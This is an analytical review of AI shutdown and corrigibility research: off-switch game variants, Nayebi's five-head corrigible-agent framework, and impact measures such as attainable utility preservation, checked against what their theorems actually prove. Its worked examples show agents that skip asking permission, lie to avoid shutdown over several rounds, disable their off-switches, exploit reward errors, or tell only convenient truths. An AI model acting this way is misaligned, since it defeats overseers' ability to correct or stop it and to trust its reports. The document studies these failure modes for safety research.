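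Carey chose the numbers to make the point, so they don't indicate how common such errors would be. Still, an off switch is meant for cases where something else has gone wrong, and the theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs are sound. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module. Such a module could probably be added to a robot that learns what people want.

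### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows which of two versions of the operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

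| Operating system | Run legacy code | Run modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees, which gives them an overall average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, because she can then infer from the question that the code is modern. Their average rises to 1.75, the best they can do without talking.

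If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make the right decision every time, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal when the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. But when communication is limited, allowing one more message can turn an assistant that always asks into one that almost never does. Giving the human more information can also make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting her see the full version number raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the best assistant then runs one type of code without asking.

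The general results are simpler when one party knows everything the other knows. An assistant can always defer to a rational human who knows everything it knows, and it never has to defer to one who knows nothing it doesn't. The second case matters because Russell's lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), start from the premise that AI systems will eventually take more information into account than people do.

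Deleting the files unasked may not be a failure on the assistant's part, since the human is better off on average. Garber and colleagues answer that a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Their examples refute the claim that the machine always defers, but not the claim that it is beneficial. Nayebi's 2025 framework for provably corrigible agents builds on this version of the game.

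### Misheard answers

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) examines a case from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. In Neth's version, Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. If the chance that her answer is misleading is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

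The arithmetic is the same as for the papers, and the original paper already allowed for a human who errs. But Alice's answer can mislead even if she is rational, because Rob may mishear her or she may be lying, perhaps to herself. However small the chance of a misleading answer, Rob will stop asking if it is confident enough. Whether Rob asks therefore depends on the beliefs it starts with. The game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want, and Neth argues that specifying the right starting beliefs is presumably just as hard. This seems to me the most damaging reply.

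 It concerns the purpose of the game and not only its assumptions.

Neth also questions whether the robot would want to learn at all. A theorem I. J. Good published in 1967 shows that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse if the agent maximises its average payoff and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally refuse free information because the information might mislead it. An agent that suspects it will update incorrectly can also rationally refuse. Real systems would have grounds for that suspicion because exact updating is computationally intractable.

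Neth grants for the sake of argument that decision theory describes AI agents, but notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to it. Theorem 1 also assumes an agent of this kind, and nobody has shown that a chatbot holds a probability distribution over what its user wants and chooses the action that is best on average.

Neth concludes that proofs of this kind face a dilemma. They can make strong assumptions and give interesting guarantees about agents that may never exist, or make weak assumptions that cover more agents but prove little. Neth overstates the original in describing it as a model in which AI agents "always defer to humans", which fits Theorem 1 but not the section with the toddler.

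### The abstract and the newspapers

The abstract of *The Off-Switch Game* is mostly accurate. It describes "a simple game" and recommends "an appropriate level of uncertainty", not as much as possible. It omits the condition that an uncertain robot defers only if the human is rational enough, although the introduction includes it. The conclusion that uncertainty "leads to safer designs" assumes that the paper's insights generalise beyond the game, and the body of the paper uses the word "believe" when it makes that claim. The paper ends by acknowledging that the game has a single round and leaving errors in the robot's model for later work.

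Journalists were much calmer about this paper than about the "kill switch", but several mistook a proof for an experiment. Templeton reported in Inverse that overly confident robots "deactivated their own off-switches", as if this had been observed. TechRadar's *Self-doubting robots could integrate more easily into society* called the work a simulation, and ZME Science called it an experiment before describing the mathematical model. Gizmodo Australia correctly called it a mathematical model.

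The most ambitious application came from Hadfield-Menell, who told reporters that with this kind of thinking Facebook might have had less of a problem with fake news. The theorem offers little support for that remark, because the human in the game knows what the plan is worth to her, while a reader who believes a false story doesn't know what the story is worth to her.

### "Provably beneficial"

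Within the game, the phrase means that if the robot waits, a rational human never ends up with less than the 0 she would have had without the robot. The owner of the papers gets either 10 or 0, never −20.

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from around the time of the paper, Russell defines the phrase in much the same way and hedges it well. He says the results hold "at least in simple cases", under assumptions that are "reasonable (if not strictly true)", and he concedes that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed. He also says that one can "formulate and solve the off-switch problem", and that Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that people might have to turn off the power at strategic moments, "may rest easier".

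Russell's (2017) conference slides presented the benefit to humans as a "desired theorem" and proposed moving the framework "gradually towards reality". By 2019 his slides had a diagram of the off-switch game with the line "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial" and no conditions beside it. A later slide, headed "Real(ish) humans", lists irrationality among the difficulties. An undated set of his slides repeats the theorem and adds "The better the AI, the better the outcome!" Russell may have stated the conditions aloud in the talk.

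Russell makes the boldest version of the claim in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes on a technology blog. He writes that uncertainty about objectives implies that "no matter how intelligent they become, machines will always defer to humans". Theorem 1 doesn't imply this, and the original paper's results on human error contradict it. A more intelligent machine would probably defer less, because it would learn people's preferences faster and would more often know things that they don't.

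In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell mentions that the claim that such a robot benefits people depends on assumptions about the robot's starting beliefs, which is the condition that Carey's robot violates. But he states without conditions that an uncertain robot has a "non-negative incentive" to let people switch it off, which is false if the owner of the papers errs a fifth of the time. Clark (2026) includes the missing condition in a few words in *The Veto Variable*, writing that uncertain agents prefer deference "under the calibration and human-rationality conditions of the off-switch literature".

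Russell's main argument, however, compares uncertain machines with the usual kind, which are given a fixed objective. A machine that is certain of its objective will override anyone who might make a mistake, whereas the robot with the papers tolerates an error rate of up to 18%. That is a good reason to build uncertainty into machines, and the critics mostly accept it. Neth calls the broad idea compatible with everything in the critique, and Carey thinks a safe shutdown module could fit within the same framework. Russell also said the approach would need decades of research, and he coauthored the paper by Garber and colleagues reporting that even an AI helping a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown.

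## A 2025 framework for provably corrigible agents

In the off-switch game, a machine defers to people because it is unsure what they want, and it stops deferring once it is sure enough or they are careless enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead rewards the machine directly for deferring. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proves that an assistant with the right five-part reward always waits for permission. Further theorems cover an assistant that has learned the reward slightly wrong, and many rounds instead of one, but they prove considerably less than the abstract claims.

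### Five criteria and five scores

Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" in 2015. Nayebi paraphrases their criteria as follows:

- **S1.** The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- **S2.** It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
- **S3.** It doesn't press the button itself or cause others to press it.
- **S4.** Any agents it creates also accept shutdown.
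- **S5.** Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The original idea of corrigibility was broader than this list. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Soares and colleagues also wanted agents that don't manipulate or deceive their programmers, and that tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break.

Nayebi adds messages to the version of the off-switch game in which the human and the assistant each know things the other doesn't. The assistant sends a message or stays silent, then acts without asking, waits for the human's answer, or switches itself off. Five "heads" each score the result, and the assistant maximises the weighted sum of their scores. The weights in the last column are an invented example.

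| Head | What it scores | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | −1 or +1 | 5 |
| $U_2$, switch access | any change in the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | 3 |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | +1 if every sentence is true, −1 otherwise | −1 or +1 | 2 |
| $U_4$, low impact | side effects, by a version of attainable utility preservation | −1 to 0 | 1 |
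| $U_5$, task | ordinary usefulness | $-B$ to $B$ | 0.01 |

### Why the assistant waits

Theorem 1 covers a single round. The weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_5$ must decrease from each head to the next and satisfy three conditions:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$
$$\alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$
$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

Here $c_{\min}$ is the mildest nonzero penalty the low-impact head can give. The example weights meet all three conditions if $B = 1$ and $c_{\min} = -0.5$. According to the theorem, every optimal assistant then waits, leaves the switch alone, tells no lies, has no measured side effects, and does its task as well as it can within those limits.

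The proof that the assistant waits needs only one comparison, between the worst score it can get by waiting and the best it can get by acting without asking. An assistant that waits but lies, causes as many side effects as possible and fails at its task still scores $5 - 2 - 1 - 0.01 = 1.99$. An assistant that acts without asking but does everything else perfectly scores $-5 + 2 + 0.01 = -2.99$. Waiting therefore scores at least 4.98 points more.

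Deference therefore follows almost directly from the definition of $U_1$, since an assistant can be expected to wait if waiting earns it five points and anything else loses it five. The theorem adds that the other four heads can't jointly outweigh the first, and its conditions specify gaps between the weights that are sufficient to ensure this.

The framework also makes no assumption about how the human decides. The household robot from the off-switch game stopped asking about the old papers if their owner erred more than about 18% of the time. Nayebi's assistant would keep asking even if the owner answered by tossing a coin. With such an owner, asking is worth 3.5, while throwing the papers away without asking is worth 7. People who worry about overconfident machines may well be willing to accept that loss.

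Other parts of the result also follow largely from the definitions. Criterion S1 requires the assistant to shut down when someone presses the button, but in this game the assistant has no choice, because the rules end the game once it has waited and the human answers "off".

The switch-access head had a more serious problem in the first version, from July 2025. Nayebi defined the "off" states to include every state that results when the human answers "off", and called a switch functional if answering "off" leads to one of those states. By this definition, a switch with its wires cut is functional, because any state that follows the answer "off" counts as an "off" state. The head therefore scores zero whatever the assistant does. The version published in February 2026 corrects this by recording separately whether the agent is on or off.

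However, the corrected head penalises change in either direction. An assistant that mends a broken switch loses points, even if it had permission, although repairing safety measures was part of the original idea of corrigibility. Theorem 1 also depends on an unstated assumption. The proof relies on the claim that "Waiting never disables the switch", but a human may approve an action that does. The proof also assumes that the assistant can always find a true message that leads to no measured side effects, which is doubtful if the approved task changes anything the head measures.

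The truthfulness head counts silence as truthful. The assistant chooses among the true messages that the other heads permit and picks the one that leads to the best task score, given how the human will respond. It may therefore tell her only the truths that improve that score. Nayebi replies that the low-impact head blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. Whether it does depends on which side effects the designer chose to measure.

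### One wrong score in a million

Real systems would have to learn at least some of these scores from examples. Theorem 2 bounds the chance of a failure in one round, where failure means that the assistant doesn't wait, lies or has a measured side effect:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}), \qquad C = \frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}$$

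The term $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned total, and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ measures how far the assistant's planning falls short of the best possible. The three margins are the smallest amounts the assistant gains by waiting, telling the truth and avoiding side effects. In the example they are 4.98, 2.98 and 0.48, so $C$ is about 2.6.

Suppose that planning is perfect and the designer has learned every head to within 0.01. The weights add up to 11.01, so the total can be wrong by about 0.11, and the bound is $2.62 \times 4 \times 0.11 \approx 1.15$. This bound is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1. If every head is accurate to within 0.001, the bound is about 0.12, which rules out any higher probability.

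Larger weights don't help, because they enlarge the errors as much as the margins. Better-balanced weights help a little, but with $c_{\min} = -0.5$ and an accuracy of 0.01, no weights can bring the bound below about 0.77.

Part of this weakness comes from a slip in the setup. Nayebi measures planning errors by the true scores, which the assistant doesn't have. Taken literally, this means that an assistant that plans perfectly never fails, however badly it has learned the scores. If planning error is measured by the learned scores instead, the same argument works with a factor of 2 rather than 4, and the bounds in the example fall to about 0.58 and 0.06.

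A larger difference between the theorems and the abstract is the kind of error each allows. The abstract claims safety "even if each head is *learned* to mean-squared error $\varepsilon$". Mean-squared error is an average, but Theorems 2 and 3 assume a limit on the error in every possible history of the game.

For example, a learned truthfulness head might be perfect except that it scores one lie as true in one of a million equally likely histories. Its mean-squared error would be 0.000004, which most engineers would consider superb. But in that one history the head is wrong by 2 points, which becomes 4 after weighting, and the bound in Theorem 2 rises to about 42. An assistant that maximises the learned score also has an incentive to use that lie if it helps with the task. A low average error on ordinary data therefore gives little protection against an agent that searches for the exceptions.

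This counts against the closing claim of the July abstract, that what remains is "the ordinary ML task of data coverage and generalization". Ordinary machine learning aims for low average error on data like the training data. A guarantee for every history is much harder to achieve, and probably impossible for a system that talks to people in natural language. In a workshop talk in January 2026, Nayebi presented a companion result under the line "Reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces", and recommended concentrating on the important parts of the state space. That is sensible advice, but the corrigibility theorems don't cover an assistant whose scores are accurate only in those parts.

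### The second round

Theorem 3 extends the game to $T$ rounds, with a discount $\gamma$ on each later round. It requires each of the three margins to be larger than

$$\varepsilon_0 = \frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by $B$. It is 11.01 in the example, and no round's score can be further from zero than that, in either direction. The purpose is to ensure that nothing the assistant could gain later outweighs what it loses by misbehaving now.

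This condition is very restrictive because the margin for side effects can't exceed $\alpha_4$, while the three weights above $\alpha_4$ all add to $B_{\max}$. The inequalities require $\gamma$ to be below 1/11 whatever the weights, and below about 0.021 for the example, compared with 0.9 for the warehouse robot earlier. An assistant covered by Theorem 3 therefore values the next round at less than a tenth of the present one, and the round after that at less than a hundredth. Nayebi's appendix gives a limit of up to 1/3 by raising $\alpha_4$, but doesn't account for the increases in the larger weights that this requires. For less short-sighted agents, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards, which can also shrink the margins.

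The restriction reflects a real problem, not just a crude proof. Nayebi doesn't specify what reward the safety heads give after a shutdown. Suppose they give none, and the human will switch the assistant off if it tells the truth this round but not if it lies. With the example weights, the assistant loses 4 points by lying. It then earns 7 points in each later round for waiting and telling the truth, and at a discount of 0.9 those rounds are together worth up to 63 points. Over a long enough game, lying earns more in total whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.36, and at 1/2 or above no choice of weights prevents this. The assistant would avoid shutdown to keep collecting its reward for deference. A designer could remove this incentive by continuing to give full marks after a shutdown.

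Within its narrow range, the theorem bounds the chance of any failure over the whole game by

$$\frac{C_\Delta\,\varepsilon_\gamma\,(1-\gamma^{-T})}{1-\gamma^{-1}}$$

where $C_\Delta$ and $\varepsilon_\gamma$ are the counterparts of $C$ and the error term in Theorem 2. The last factor is the sum $1 + 1/\gamma + 1/\gamma^2 + \dots$ with one term per round. Since $\gamma$ is below 1/11, every additional round multiplies the bound by more than 11. With the example weights, a discount of 0.01 and every head accurate to within 0.001, the bound is 0.20 for one round and 20 for two. For ten rounds, the heads would have to be accurate to within about $5 \times 10^{-21}$ before the bound excluded anything.

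The abstract's statement that the probability of violating any safety property "is bounded" is true but uninformative, because every probability is at most 1. If there are no errors, the theorem gives a failure probability of zero, but it still applies only to very short-sighted agents.

Theorem 3 also covers a "control meter" that runs from 0 (full human oversight) to 1 (none). If no failure occurs, the chance that the meter exceeds a level $\lambda$ within $T$ rounds is at most $\exp(-\lambda^2/2T)$. For ten rounds and a level of 0.9, this bound is 96%.

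Criterion S4, which covers the agents an assistant creates, enters the framework only with these longer games. Nayebi satisfies it by defining the action of creating an agent so that the new agent inherits the same five heads and weights. This is a reasonable design rule, but the theorem assumes it and doesn't show that an assistant would build such successors if it could build different ones.

### Who benefits

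The abstract also claims "net human benefit", meaning that people do at least as well with the assistant as they would by shutting it down at once. Proposition 3 proves this for a single round, on two conditions that the abstract omits. The first is that the human is vigilant, meaning she switches the assistant off whenever its plan looks worse than shutdown, given what she knows. The second, "caution", is that shutting down at the start isn't harmful on average.

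Nayebi calls the vigilance assumption "mild" in the introduction. It may be mild for someone approving one plan with plenty of time, but it excludes a tired employee who approves the two-hundredth request of the day without reading it. Proposition 2 includes such a case, in which a plan is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the human always says yes. The assistant waits, tells the truth, gets permission and carries out the harmful plan. The same proposition describes an assistant that ignores the off switch but is still beneficial, so neither corrigibility nor benefit implies the other.

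The paper states this as a formal result, and in the January talk Nayebi told the audience that overseers who aren't vigilant "can cause corrigibility to not be beneficial". Only the abstract, which is the part most people will read, omits it.

Theorem 2 still guarantees a benefit in one round if the learning errors are small. If safe behaviour is worth 0.5 on average in the running example, every head must be accurate to within about 0.003. The abstract cites Theorem 3 for the claim that the assistant ensures a net benefit over many rounds "even if" it has learned the heads imperfectly, but Theorem 3 does not prove this for any positive error. Its condition requires the worst safe round to be worth at least $B$. No round can be worth more than $B$, so every safe round must be worth exactly $B$, and the formula for the tolerable error then gives zero.

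### Checking an agent after a hack

Proposition 4 covers the case where an attacker has rewritten the assistant's five heads. It states that whether an agent will ever violate corrigibility is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every agent and environment.

The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question for every program. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it in the background and misbehaves if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether such agents will misbehave could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

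The abstract reports this accurately. Its word "arbitrary" is important because the result rules out a single checker for all agents but still allows proofs about particular agents, such as one that can only wait. In the slides, Nayebi likewise rules out only a "general safety filter" that would work for all agents and environments.

Proposition 5 describes a "decidable island" where a randomised test can quickly certify that an agent is safe over a limited number of steps, without revealing the model's weights or its users' data. The proposition defines an agent as safe if the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. But the test in Nayebi's proof runs the agent repeatedly, adds noise for privacy and labels the agent safe if the estimated rate of violations is below a quarter, so an agent that breaks the rules in one run out of a hundred would probably pass.

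A better test probably can't repair the proposition. One could build an agent that guesses a solution to a logical puzzle at random and misbehaves only if the guess is right. A fast test for whether the probability of misbehavior is zero would then show whether the puzzle has a solution, and most computer scientists believe no fast method can do this for all such puzzles. The published version keeps the same definition of safety, and its abstract still says an auditor can certify safety in this way.

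Sampling does support a weaker claim. If an auditor sees no violations in 1,000 independent runs, the true violation rate is probably below about 0.3%. This evidence is useful and fits Nayebi's recommendation of repeated audits, but a rare failure could still be disastrous.

### From "implementable" to "complete"

The July abstract began with a claim to "the first implementable framework for corrigibility", but the paper contains no implementation or experiments. It suggests a measurement for each head, such as fact-checking for truthfulness and an ordinary reward learned from human feedback for the task, but nobody had shown that these measurements are close to the accuracy the theorems need.

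In November 2025 Nayebi revised the abstract, replacing "implementable" with "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game" and removing the sentence about an ordinary ML task. The version published in February 2026 adds that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs". Authors don't often make real corrections like these. But the phrases "mean-squared error" and "net human benefit" remain, and "complete" is a strong word for a framework that assumes S4 and penalises repairs.

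The best case for the framework is that it makes the trade-offs between goals explicit. Many companies train assistants with a single learned score that mixes helpfulness, honesty and obedience, and nobody can tell from that score how much helpfulness would outweigh an instruction to stop. With five separate heads, the designer has to choose their relative weights and can publish them, and an auditor can test each head separately. The designer can also use Theorem 2 to find which margins matter most. In the example, the side-effects margin accounts for about four fifths of $C$, so more accuracy or a larger gap would help most there.

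Nayebi goes further and argues that only separate heads can work, because Proposition 1 shows that no single reward can satisfy all five criteria. The proof relies on environments where an agent can tamper with its reward, replacing it with one more than twice as large as any genuine reward. But the weighted sum of five heads is also a single number, and a large enough reward for tampering would outweigh it too. The assistant in Theorems 1 to 3 avoids this problem mainly because the game doesn't include tampering. Nayebi answers that the gaps between the weights prevent the problem, and the published version adds a penalty for changing the assistant's values, but a large enough reward could outweigh any finite penalty.

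Other researchers have tended to repeat the formal claim. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper on balancing an agent's autonomy against human control, describes Nayebi's framework as one that "provably satisfies corrigibility criteria without requiring preference uncertainty", which is fair for a single round. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a different construction, which turns nearly any goal into one that accepts updates. The paper claims that this construction meets S1, S2, S3 and S5, and that an extension addresses S4. It appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, and its abstract there says that existing work "does not specify goals that are both corrigible and competitive with alternatives". Nayebi's assistant may not be competitive, since its task has the lowest weight of the five.

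## Impact measures and the claim of avoiding side effects

The low-impact head in Nayebi's framework uses a version of attainable utility preservation, an older method that penalizes an agent for changing what it could do later. Researchers call this kind of penalty an impact measure. The paper that introduced attainable utility preservation proves almost nothing about side effects. Its evidence comes from experiments in tiny simulated worlds, which the abstract doesn't mention.

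A designer can easily reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, but listing everything it should leave alone on the way is much harder. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives a reason to penalise change in general: the world is already fairly good by people's standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

Crude penalties backfire, however. A robot penalized for every difference from the starting state is penalized even when the hands of a clock move. A penalty for irreversible changes alone stops working as soon as the task requires one. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of making an omelette. Once the agent breaks the eggs, it has lost its reward for reversibility, so it receives no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

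Relative reachability, from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), accounts for the size of the damage. It measures how easily the agent can still reach each state. With a discount of 0.9, a state two steps away scores 0.81, one four steps away scores 0.66, and an unreachable one scores 0. The penalty is the average drop in these scores compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

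### A crate in the way

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, look at goals instead of states. Besides its main reward $R$, the agent has a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward it could collect for goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued only that goal. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

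$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The fraction is the average change in the auxiliary values divided by their average if the agent does nothing. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight this change gets.

Suppose a robot can reach a door either by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate will be stuck permanently, or by walking around the crate. Pushing earns a reward of 1, and walking around earns 0.9 because it takes longer. To simplify the arithmetic, each route counts as a single action.

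| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Push the crate | Walk around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate by the window | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Crate by the far wall | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Robot by the window | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Pushing the crate changes the values by a total of 17 out of 20, a fraction of 0.85. Walking around it changes them by 2, a fraction of 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the paper's default, pushing is worth $1 - 0.57 = 0.43$ and walking around is worth $0.9 - 0.07 = 0.83$. The robot therefore walks around the crate, although nobody told it that crates matter. It would push the crate if $\lambda$ were below about 0.13.

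The robot is also penalised for getting closer to the window, because that makes it better at the third goal. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so hiding from its engineers would raise all its auxiliary values.

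### One theorem and five small worlds

Under the paper's Theorem 1, Q-learning converges on this reward, meaning the agent's table of estimates approaches fixed values over time. This isn't obvious, because the penalty depends on values the agent is still learning. A further proposition is that rescaling the rewards makes no important difference.

Side effects do not appear in either result. Theorem 1 would still be true if the method never prevented any damage, and it even covers $\lambda = 0$, where there is no penalty and the robot pushes the crate into the corner.

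The case for the method rests on five grid worlds, small boards of squares with one possible side effect each. The agent might wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a vase it has just rescued back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person. With 30 random auxiliary goals, the full version of the method got the best possible outcome in all five worlds. An ordinary learner failed three and relative reachability failed two. Turner and colleagues suggest that random goals work because the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others.

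The full version plans nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A simpler version that learns by Q-learning, as in Theorem 1, disabled its off-switch. It compares each action with a single step of inaction, after which it could still disable the switch on the next step. So for an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, with the paper's discount of 0.996, disabling the switch changes the value by only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. Setting $\lambda$ above 1 makes this version leave the switch alone, but then it never reaches the goal square in any of the worlds.

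According to the abstract, the approach "induces conservative, effective behavior" even with random auxiliary goals. The sentence doesn't claim a proof, and experiments in small worlds support it for the full version. But the abstract's only example is a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment, and the abstract doesn't indicate that the evidence comes from boards with a few dozen states. Turner repeated the sentence in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), although the abstract of the follow-up paper had already specified that the method avoided side effects "in toy environments".

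### A larger game

*SafeLife 1.0* (December 2019) introduced a much harder test and said that impact measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried an impact measure on SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs green patterns, which does not affect the reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's view of the game into a single number. That number was the only auxiliary goal. Training took five million steps on most tasks. The baseline was the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

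| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy | 28% | higher |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create grey cells, with others appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

The abstract's claim that the agent avoids "many side effects" is fair, but some of the results are puzzling. A crude penalty on any change from the starting state prevented more side effects than the paper's method on two of the tasks, although the agent earned less reward. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, whereas more goals had helped in the small worlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain the difference.

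A theorem in the appendix is more relevant to side effects. If the agent can get from one state to another and back within a few steps, no auxiliary value can differ much between the two. With rewards between 0 and 1, the experiments' discount of 0.97, and three steps each way, the difference is at most 2.9 out of a possible 33. The penalty for easily reversible actions is therefore small.

The paper cites this result to support its statement that the penalty is "in proportion to irreversibility", but the theorem doesn't prove that. The theorem limits the penalty for harmless actions, whereas protecting the crate requires a guarantee that harmful actions receive a large penalty. Without the two crate goals in the example above, pushing the crate and walking around it would receive the same penalty, and the robot would push it.

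### Four words in an abstract

Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. Each task is to reach some state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. An agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for every task that requires an intact vase.

This creates a new problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. If a person is about to eat sushi, the agent can keep sushi-related tasks possible by taking it away. To prevent this, they imagine a second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents could have finished it.

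Suppose the real agent needs $n$ steps for a task and the imaginary one needs $m$. In a deterministic world, the real agent's credit is $\gamma^{\max(n,m)}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This is never more than $\gamma^m$, the credit it would get by following the baseline policy. Interference therefore never earns more credit than following the baseline, and this inequality is essentially the whole proof of Proposition 2.

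The argument fails when the environment is random. In an example from the paper's appendix, a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The method simulates the two agents separately, so if the real agent does nothing, the vase survives in both simulations in $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of cases. If the real agent guards its own vase, this rises to 90%, so it earns more reward on tasks that need the vase by interfering. The appendix proposes giving both agents the same random outcomes, but says it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

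The abstract says that the approach avoids interference incentives "in the deterministic case", which is the assumption that the proof needs. It claims a formal result only for interference, and supports the claim of avoiding side effects with tests in grid worlds. The paper's conclusion omits the deterministic condition and says that the method "does not introduce interference incentives", although the next paragraph lists the stochastic case as future work.

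### What counts as doing nothing

The choice of baseline is a problem for all of these methods. If the agent compares the world with one in which it never acted, it has a reason to undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt may then put it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Turner and colleagues avoid this in the 2019 paper with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from then on.

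But the stepwise baseline also removes good reasons for an agent to undo the effects of its actions. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer to compare with inaction from the start, and suggest preventing the conveyor-belt problem by rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reply that a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, and they consider the problem unsolved.

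Doing nothing can also be dangerous, as Lindner and colleagues point out, for example when the agent is driving on a motorway. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends the approach to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusting $\lambda$ after each observed failure. The danger of doing nothing matters here because the paper's bound on the long-run failure rate assumes a fallback action that never causes harm. The paper states this assumption in its body but not in its abstract.

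### Whose options, and which agent's?

The penalty measures how much changes, regardless of whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is penalized for the total mass of its waste. It will choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Designers can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what they care about, but then they must again write down their values, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

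*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the penalty also concerns only the agent's own abilities. Turner addressed this limitation in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that if people can still correct the agent, and the agent can still do what they want, people's prospects can't fall too far. Turner added that this does not always hold and that it is hard to define what a person is able to do.

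Later work has changed the penalty or done without it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but counts only changes for the worse. In the 2019 experiments, the agent penalized only for losses disabled its off-switch. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests for side effects without a penalty. It measures whether language-model agents will spend extra fuel to avoid driving over animals that their task doesn't mention, and every model hit wild animals more often than farm animals.

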